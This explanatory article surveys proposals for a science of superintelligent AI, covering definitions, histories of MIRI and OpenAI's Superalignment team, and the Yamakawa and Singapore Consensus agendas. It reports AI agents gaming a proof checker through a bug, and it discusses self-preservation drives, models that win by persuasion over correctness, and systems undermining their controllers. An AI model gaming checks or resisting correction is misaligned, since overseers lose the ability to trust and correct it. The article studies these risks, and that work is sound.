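# A science of superintelligent machines: the proposals, the research areas and the problem of testing

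## What is a superintelligent machine, and why might it need a science of its own?

A superintelligent machine, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical computer system that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and for decades it interested mostly mathematicians, philosophers and novelists. Over the past ten years the largest AI companies have made human-level machines a working goal, so what might come after them is now a practical question. Some researchers now argue that people should study superintelligent machines before they exist, in a discipline separate from the engineering that keeps today's products safe. Others think that ordinary engineering, applied to one model after another, will be enough.

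### Three definitions

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He argued that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo observed that writers who quote the passage almost always leave this condition out. The omission matters because much of the research in this field tries to find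 out whether the condition can hold.

Three decades later, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, social skill and wisdom. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

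*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report released in June and revised in November, sets a higher bar. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as one median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. The report illustrates the gap with a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group, and would do it perhaps ten times faster. The group is about as big as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. Bostrom excluded such bodies from his definition, but under this one an ASI has to outperform them.

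The definition limits humans to 2010 tools because better tools make people more capable, so the standard of "human performance" would otherwise keep changing. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that does no better with a large group of human helpers than without them. They decided against it, partly because it suggests that people would have become useless, when they would still have to decide which results are worth having. They treat all these thresholds as informal marks on a continuum. The Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical average of performance over all computable tasks, provides the mathematical basis for that continuum.

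The term AGI also has other meanings. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses it for systems "generally smarter than humans", a higher bar than the median person. In September 2026 the company presented its model GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Such an announcement means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

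Breadth matters in every version of superintelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, but Genewein and colleagues do not count either as superintelligent because each excels in only one domain. AlphaGo cannot write a letter, plan a research programme or talk its operators out of a decision. Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that can design machines, and worries about control mostly concern a machine that understands people and computers as well as it understands its task. Narrow systems can still do great harm. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch pointed out that a program built only to maximise investment returns might set off a war.

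The systems of late 2026 fit awkwardly into this scheme. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that in November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had, by the third day, proved a quantum computing conjecture dating from 2008. The same month, OpenAI limited a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. In testing, it had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These results in a few fields are remarkable, but so is the unevenness of the systems' abilities. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, very intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted"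 by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September, that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Genewein and colleagues take a middle position, that current models already exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### What more computing power does for a digital mind

Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near that of humans, because digital minds have several properties that brains lack and that improve as computers improve.

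Speed is the most obvious way a machine could surpass people. A current language model can process several books in seconds. More computing power also lets a model solve a problem faster, either by finishing each step sooner or by following many lines of reasoning at once. Memory also scales. Today's models already retain large parts of the internet, and the amount of material a model can use at one time could grow far beyond what a person can manage.

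Engineers can copy a model exactly, including everything it has learned, which no one can do with a person. A company with one system that does a job well can therefore run as many copies as its chips allow. It can also pause them, back them up and move them to other hardware. A human expert takes decades to train, and most of what she learned is lost when she dies.

Copies can also share what they learn. An AI model learns through small changes to its internal numbers, and identical copies can pool those changes directly, so all of them can gain what one has learned. People have to share what they learn through language, and some of it is lost both when the speaker puts it into words and when the listener interprets them.

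These advantages grow with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. People also benefit from faster computers, but much less, so the gap widens. However, brains may use energy more efficiently than digital hardware ever will. Genewein and colleagues also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that slow communication is a strength in humans because it forces them to form deep abstractions, whereas a machine that can take in everything may never need to learn how. Nor is it clear that a million copies of a human-level system would add up to something superhuman. For example, a thousand mediocre chess players voting on each move do not play as well as a grandmaster. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem can be solved by adding more copies, which matters a good deal because copies are easier to buy than other improvements.

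### Why developers cannot look up a model's goals

People have a complete description of an AI system, which is why they can copy it. They understand far less of it than this suggests, because of how developers make these systems.

A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that programmers write line by line. Programmers write a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These numbers start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish. A training program then feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Koch described the same principle in 2015 for programs that recognise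 faces and play video games, and it still applies, though at a far larger scale. In further rounds of training, people or automatic checkers score the model's answers and its attempts at longer tasks, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training produces a working model in the form of a file of numbers. The file contains no written instruction to be honest or obey the operator, or to do the opposite. If the finished model has something like goals, they are spread across the numbers in a form that nobody chose, and developers have to infer them from behaviour. But the same behaviour fits many goals. One model may tell the truth because training gave it a stable tendency towards truth, and another because true answers happened to score well. The two will look alike until they meet a situation in which a false answer would score better. Interpretability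 researchers try to read the numbers themselves, to find out what a trained model represents and computes inside.

### Alignment, control and coexistence

The field has separate words for the different things people want from a powerful machine. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Control means keeping the ability to limit, correct or stop a system, whatever its goals. Coexistence means a lasting relationship between people and superintelligent systems in which people survive and keep a meaningful say over their lives, whether or not they control those systems. Older writing tends not to distinguish these. For example, Koch summarised Bostrom's "control problem" as the whole challenge of getting safe and beneficial outcomes from a superintelligent machine.

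It is fairly easy to control an AI system without aligning it for as long as people can understand what it produces. A laboratory could isolate a system with bad goals, inspect all its output and switch it off at the first sign of trouble.

An AI could also be aligned without being under human control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, warns that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Suppose a system ran a country's economy just as its citizens wished, by means that none of them could follow. They might keep a formal right to overrule it, but they could not tell when to use that right.

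Both aims could also succeed and still leave most people badly off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, argues that if companies did manage to align and control superintelligent systems, they would have created an extreme concentration of power, because the machines would obey a tiny handful of people. Coexistence would then fail for everyone else. Some people also question whether a good life alongside such machines requires human control at all. By early December 2026, commentators were openly debating a "handover" of the future to aligned superintelligent systems. Zvi opposes a handover but concedes that once somebody has built such a system, every known alternative looks even worse in some way.

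### The case for a separate science, and the case against

The argument for a new discipline starts from the fact that current safety methods rely on human judgement. A person reads two answers and marks the better one, or an expert looks over a model's code. When the person scoring the answers can no longer tell a right one from a persuasive one, training rewards the model for being persuasive. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were then setting up a team at OpenAI to work on this problem, wrote that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. I LIKE IT's *OpenAI formează o nouă echipă pentru a ține sub control entitățile AI* carried their statement in Romanian.

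Replacing the person with an automatic checker helps only if the checker has no flaws to exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents denounced the cheating and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop it. The experiment is evidence that strong optimisation finds flaws in a checker. Because it involved an ordinary software bug and systems that people could still follow, it is much weaker evidence about what a superhuman system would do.

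Engineers usually learn from accidents. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find the cracked part, and the next aeroplane is safer. But a system that outwits its supervisors might leave nobody able to fix the next one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology and concluded that "we can't just be reactive". It also called making a superintelligence safe an open research question.

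Open research questions take time to answer, and nobody knows how much time is left before superintelligence. CBS News reported estimates of one to ten years from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects it to take years, if not decades, for AI to comprehensively match even human-level skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. If humans can no longer check the machine, if some failures are permanent and if the research is slow, then the work has to begin before the machine exists. It must therefore rely on theory and on proxy systems, which are existing systems that researchers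 study in place of a superintelligent one. Product testing does not normally work this way, which is the main reason to treat the subject as a science of its own.

The opposing view is that safety engineering can develop alongside the systems. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that developers should release successively stronger models, watch what goes wrong in real use, fix it and continue, in a "tight feedback loop". Small steps would minimize the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right". The essay added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning without real-world experience very difficult. This is a fair objection, because researchers could waste years on a theory of the wrong kind of machine. Genewein and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether an ASI would be based on neural networks at all.

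The step-by-step approach depends on each step being small enough to survive and on developers being able to see what went wrong. The second condition is already in some doubt, because OpenAI's November statement says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Feedback therefore gets worse as it becomes more important. OpenAI proposes to keep the step-by-step approach but have laboratories agree on a series of limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that safeguards are in place before passing each limit. As a shared measure, the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. It wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,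 noted that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal also leaves a scientific problem, because deciding whether a laboratory may pass a limit requires judging how well monitoring will work on a more capable model than any yet tested. Experience with weaker models can answer that only if the stronger one fails in similar ways.

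## Who has called for such a science, and what happened next?

### I. J. Good and the docile machine

Good had thought about control for some years before he wrote, in 1965, that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be "docile enough" to explain how to keep it in check. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already thought that an intelligence explosion might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

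Good turned neither idea into a research programme. His 1965 paper has ten sections, and none of their headings mentions control. Most of the paper is a theory of how brains store and recall meaning, because Good believed that designers would have to understand human thought before they could build a machine that exceeded it. He left the question of control for the machine to answer. This is circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already honest, and making it honest is a large part of what they would need advice on. Good later grew more pessimistic. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), reported that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be "extinction".

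### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, was among the first to work on the problem full time. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring about superintelligence sooner. He changed his mind when he concluded that greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he asked researchers to work out a machine's goals before they built one that could improve itself, since afterwards they might have no chance to correct it. He suggested that the machine treat its programmers' statement of its goals as fallible evidence of what they meant, so that it would have its own reason to accept corrections.

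*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion. Nobody built a Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky soon regarded the 2001 design as obsolete. The institute did attract interest in the question, with some unintended effects. For example, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the institute's annual conference in 2010.

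### Safety engineering and the study of possible minds

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called outright for a new science. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) attacked machine ethics, a field that tries to teach machines to make moral decisions. Yampolskiy thought people needed machines that were safe and obeyed the law, not machines that debated right and wrong. He challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove their own safety even while redesigning themselves. No one has done this for anything like a modern neural network. He also wanted boards to review dangerous AI research, as they do medical trials.

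His next proposal was much broader. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) proposed "intellectology", a field that would study all possible minds and include AI as one branch. Intellectologists would classify the designs a mind can have and find a consistent way to measure intelligence across them. They would look for the lowest level of intelligence that still counts as general and the highest that physics allows. They would also study self-improving systems and how well a less intelligent mind can understand a more intelligent one. He compared the moment to Galileo's first astronomical observations and the discovery of the structure of DNA.

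Yampolskiy starts from the premise that a mind is a kind of software. If so, a string of binary digits can describe any mind, every such string is a whole number, and the possible minds form a list. The list has no end, because one can take a mind whose favourite number is N, copy it, change the favourite number to N + 1, and repeat. Each copy knows something the last one did not, which for Yampolskiy makes it a different mind. The minds of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived are a tiny part of this list. Each mind has a finite number of states, but there is no upper limit on that number, so some minds have far more states than a human mind does. By the pigeonhole principle (a hundred pigeons cannot each have their own box if there are only ninety boxes), a person cannot match every state of such a mind with a separate state of their own. Yampolskiy concludes that people can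 never fully understand these minds.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Yampolskiy also produces infinitely many minds by taking one design and adding ever longer pauses after each step, but a slower copy is no harder to understand than a fast one. The pigeonhole argument shows only that people cannot keep a separate picture of every state in their heads, but they understand multiplication without having seen every product. Yampolskiy says one mind can understand another's function if it predicts the other's output with high accuracy. Accuracy comes in degrees, and counting states cannot show how much of it people would need to stay safe.

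Intellectology seems to have attracted few researchers besides its founder. In *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2017) asked which non-boring activities minds could perform in their lifetimes. *Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, by Carey, Maas and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, presented seven papers, four on strategy and three proposing research directions. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (2023) still introduced intellectology as a "nascent" discipline, nine years after he first proposed it.

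### MIRI's agenda and its change of course

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and concentrated on mathematics. Its agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, asked researchers to begin with problems that would remain even if computing power were unlimited. Chess was one of their examples. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess on an unlimited computer, but it took another 47 years for a real machine to beat the world champion. Shannon's procedure could never run in practice, but it gave later programmers something to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could yet write down even an impractical version of an aligned superintelligence. For example, no theory explained how a machine should reason about a world that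 contains the machine itself, or why it would let its operators correct it.

The agenda produced mathematical results. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, showed how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved. Meanwhile, neural networks improved much faster than the theory did. In 2017 MIRI opened a second line of research, most of which it kept private, and in December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed.

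Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research at the institute. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It therefore set out to persuade governments to halt development of the most advanced systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

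MIRI has made the longest attempt so far to develop the theory before the machines exist, and by its own account the theory came too slowly. But at most a few dozen people worked on it, and they studied idealised reasoners when the industry was about to commit to trained networks. Their failure is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but we can't infer much from it about what a larger effort, or one with a different focus, could do.

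### The 2015 open letter and "machine behaviour"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter on AI after a conference in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, the founders of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The letter said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and called for research on making them robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

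*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, set out research topics ranging from labour markets and the legal liability of self-driving cars to machines that might resist being switched off. It divided the technical problems into verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against attack, and control (if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?). It treated superintelligence as a long-term version of these problems, so researchers who thought an intelligence explosion was fantasy could still endorse it.

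Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Earlier calls had mostly reached people who already worried about superintelligence, whereas this one made the subject respectable in ordinary computer science departments. But its request was also vaguer, so a grant for "robust and beneficial" AI could go to work with no bearing on superhuman machines.

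*Machine Behaviour* (2019), which Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian, Nick Obradovich and twenty colleagues published in Nature, came from outside AI safety. They observed that most people who studied algorithms also built them, and that builders tend to check whether a system does its job. They wanted behavioural scientists to study machines the way biologists study animals, from the outside and in their usual surroundings. They borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the science of animal behaviour: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual develops it, what function it serves and how it evolved. For a machine, development includes its training, and evolution includes the way companies copy and reuse successful code. They also wanted to study machines in groups and among people, because trading programs, for example, can together cause a market crash that no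 test of a single program would predict.

They wrote mainly about existing systems such as news feeds, pricing algorithms and self-driving cars. Their approach matters for superintelligence because researchers can use it without first understanding the machine's internals. It has since become popular for studying language models. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 experiments that psychologists had designed for people. It made good choices between gambles but did badly at causal reasoning, and small changes in wording could cause it to make mistakes. Unlike the animals Tinbergen studied, a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment it is in, and it may behave differently as a result.

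### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI, which was itself trying to build such machines, made the largest promise. On 5 July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the work. The company thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to steer or control such a system. It focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

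The team planned to have AI do most of the research. It would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. To train this researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help judge work that people find difficult to evaluate. It would then search automatically for problems in the model's behaviour and internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI's criteria for success included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved the problem.

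Leike said in an interview that year that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. He thought people needed only to align the next generation of models, which would be substantially easier, and could then use those models to help align their successors. This plan applies Good's idea of a docile machine one generation at a time. Smaller steps make each check easier, but the plan is still circular, because a flaw that people miss in one generation could affect the research it does on the next.

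In the team's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The larger model performed better than its supervisor. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

The team lasted a little over ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024, and on 17 May OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved their team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Sutskever made no public complaint, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI and that he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about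 the company's core priorities for quite some time, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to continue the work.

Four days after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that it got far less, from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. According to one of them, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the rest in the final year. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even under the most generous reading, the team's share of the total would shrink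 as the company acquired more. If the total doubled, the team's share would fall to 10%. The sources were anonymous, but they all agreed that the team received far less than promised, and Leike's public complaint fits their account.

### The organisations of 2024 to 2026

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company said that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, so that commercial pressure would not distort the research. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. By the end of that year it had published no technical research, so outsiders could not judge whether it had a method.

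The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Its central idea had appeared earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It could also guard against other AI systems by estimating how likely their actions were to cause harm. The paper gives a design and an argument for it, but nobody has shown that such a system would stay free of goals if its abilities were superhuman.

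Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 in an essay called *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. By "humanist" he meant systems that stay within limits and always serve people. Medicine was to be an early field, though a machine that surpasses doctors only at diagnosis would be too narrow to count as superintelligent in the usual sense. Earlier that year, Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, against about 20% for doctors working without their usual aids. This result measures the system's ability, not whether it can be contained. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer on containment.

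Governments have also begun to fund the work. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute, 2025) opened a British-led fund of over £15 million for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government, which awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. The winners include LawZero's Scientist AI and projects in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The AI Security Institute pays up to £1 million per project, with an average grant of about £450,000. The fund covers powerful AI systems in general, and it is too early to judge its results.

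Researchers have also begun to set up journals and conferences for the field, with mixed success. The University of Exeter's *Superintelligence Conference* took place in September 2025, and its organisers scheduled another for 9 to 11 September 2026. In *SiC26 Call for Papers*, Mesnage (2026) acknowledged that superintelligence has no agreed definition and hoped the conference would help produce one. The conference's topics ranged from the limits of larger models to brain tissue grown for computing and machine-made art, and a full paper could run to only four pages. MDPI's *Journal of Superintelligence* has so far published little related to its title. *J. Superintelligence, Volume 1, Issue 1* (2026) consists of a two-page editorial and a paper on how virtual power plants should set prices under carbon trading.

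The Alignment Journal has the much clearer purpose of addressing the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. When it announced its editors in 2026, it was still inviting its first papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its advisers and editors include Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training models on human feedback at OpenAI; Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate; and Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that relies heavily on automation for alignment research, much as the Superalignment team had planned to do.

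The journal's editors ask for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, a proof that some safety guarantee is impossible, or an attempt at a theory that failed might qualify, the last only if the reason for the failure is clear. The editors will normally reject new benchmarks, as well as papers that describe what someone found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. This standard suits a science of machines that do not exist yet, because results tied to one current model may not apply to them. But it also excludes much current safety research, and the editors are betting, as MIRI did, that general theory will describe the machines companies actually build.

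## What do the published research agendas cover?

Three of the published research agendas start from very different assumptions about control. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, assumes that people will not be able to control a superintelligence as they wish. More than 100 researchers and officials who met in Singapore in 2025 looked for ways to keep control. A team at Google DeepMind assumed that somebody will solve the safety problem well enough, and asked how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence.

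### Post-Singularity Symbiosis: planning for the loss of control

The singularity is a popular name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, proposed a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which would study how people could survive and keep their values in a world dominated by a superintelligence. He thinks of the field as a precaution. Nobody will need its results if superintelligence is more than a century away, if humanity decides not to build it, or if someone finds a way to control it, but he considers these possibilities too uncertain to rely on.

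Yamakawa starts from three premises. "Superintelligence arrival realism" is the view that a superintelligence beyond human control will probably come, because the technology keeps improving and would be difficult to stop. "Superintelligence-centered long-termism" is the assumption that any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and hardware. He takes this from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The third premise, "conditional preservation of human values", is really an aim. If the other two hold, people should look for ways to adapt while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

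Yamakawa divides the research into three areas. In one, the analysis of superintelligence, researchers would study its motives, decisions and behaviour before it exists. For example, they could simulate societies of AI agents to see what values emerge, and whether these might include "universal altruism", a concern for all intelligent life. They would also look for things that could destabilise a society of superintelligences. He suggests such machines might be too averse to risk, because they would lack the human tendency to assume that life will go on as normal.

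Another theme in this area is how useful people would be to a superintelligence. A machine that wants to preserve itself may have little reason to look after people who are no use to it, even if it is not hostile. Yamakawa points out that AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, and that machines might also draw on human labour or use human culture to build their own ethics. He wants researchers to estimate when people would stop being necessary. AlphaGo is a discouraging example, because its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

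The second area is guidance, which means influencing a superintelligence in people's favour. One theme is communication. An AI modelled on the human brain, and easier for people to understand, might act as an interpreter between them and the superintelligence. Another theme is deterrence. Yamakawa suggests that people might develop a worldwide switch to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or pretend to have kill switches that do not exist. He warns that this could destroy trust between the two sides. A more basic problem is that a superintelligence could learn of the bluff, because he proposed it on a public website and language models learn from such sites.

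Yamakawa also wants people to help a new superintelligence become more intelligent as quickly as possible. They would invest in basic physics and materials research beforehand, so that slow experiments didn't hold it back. He links this to dangers an advanced civilisation might face, such as threats from extraterrestrial intelligence. This is an odd goal for a system that nobody controls, because every gain in its abilities would probably weaken whatever influence people still had.

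The third area, human enhancement, is mostly about society, despite its name. Researchers would ask what gives life purpose when people no longer need to work, how to pass on skills and culture, and how to organise a decentralised society so that one failing superintelligence does less damage. They would also consider settling space, although Yamakawa accepts that this may not save people from a superintelligence that seeks to harm them. He adds ten draft principles for human survival. Several of them, such as respecting diversity and taking a long-term view, would be good advice in a world without AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could test them.

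*Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), a later version of the agenda, added the well-being of AI systems to the field's aims. The agenda does not aim for control but still depends partly on alignment, because a superintelligence with the wrong values would have no reason to accept guidance. A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a later statement of the same idea, objected that equal coexistence would require solving alignment or control. This objection is strong against guidance but weaker against the work on society, since a decentralised society might limit the damage from a badly aligned system as well as from a well-aligned one that fails.

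### The Singapore Consensus: keeping control

The Singapore meeting, held on 26 April 2025 with participants from 11 countries, produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark sat on the planning committee with five others, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also contributed, although his institute is pessimistic about alignment research.

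The committee compiled a draft from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and about a dozen other research agendas. The participants then commented on it over several rounds. They agreed on what to study, but the document records that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI within the next several years. Some think it implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

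The research falls into three areas. One is risk assessment, which means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the uplift study, which compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not, on a task such as planning a cyberattack. The agenda also calls for a better science of measurement, because a test may measure a model's skill at taking tests instead of the intended ability. Outside auditors should ideally work double-blind, so that they cannot copy the model and its developer cannot see their tests.

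Development covers specifying the intended behaviour, designing the system, and verifying that it meets the specification. AGI can be treated as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and one set of proposals would leave one of them out. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about proteins but lacks autonomy and generality, while a robotic lawnmower has a good deal of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control. However, a superintelligence by the usual definitions needs both generality and high intelligence, so only removing autonomy could produce a superintelligence that is safer by design.

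Control, the third area, covers monitoring and intervention once a system exists. It includes off-switches, procedures for replacing a harmful output with a safe one, and mechanisms built into chips that could report or block what someone runs on them. The *Singapore Consensus* treats superintelligence mainly in one subsection of this area, on systems that may actively try to undermine the people controlling them. It names five lines of research:

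- **Scalable oversight** would allow a weaker supervisor to judge the work of a stronger system, for example by having two strong systems debate each other. The participants warn that such methods might not work on superhuman systems.
- **Corrigibility** research tries to design agents that let an authorised person change their goals or shut them down. It belongs to agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and act.
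- **Containment** aims to keep a risky system from getting out, and to keep thieves from getting in.
- **Non-agentic guardrails** are AI systems without goals of their own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, that would block dangerous actions by other systems.
- **Human-centric oversight** asks what people could control even in principle, given how fast they think and how much detail they can attend to.

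For the last of these, the participants cite a law from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics. Under this law, a control system can generally guarantee safety only if it is at least as complex as the system it controls. If this applied to every kind of control, people could guarantee very little about a superintelligence. But a locked door can hold a prisoner far more complex than itself, because it has to prevent only one kind of action. Ashby's law is therefore a better argument against supervising everything a superintelligence does than against imposing a few specific limits on it, though a system that looks for ways around those limits might still find them.

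The participants left out policy research and wrote that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. They ended with half a page on society, which covers how infrastructure could withstand AI-enabled disruption and how institutions might adapt to AI systems that act independently.

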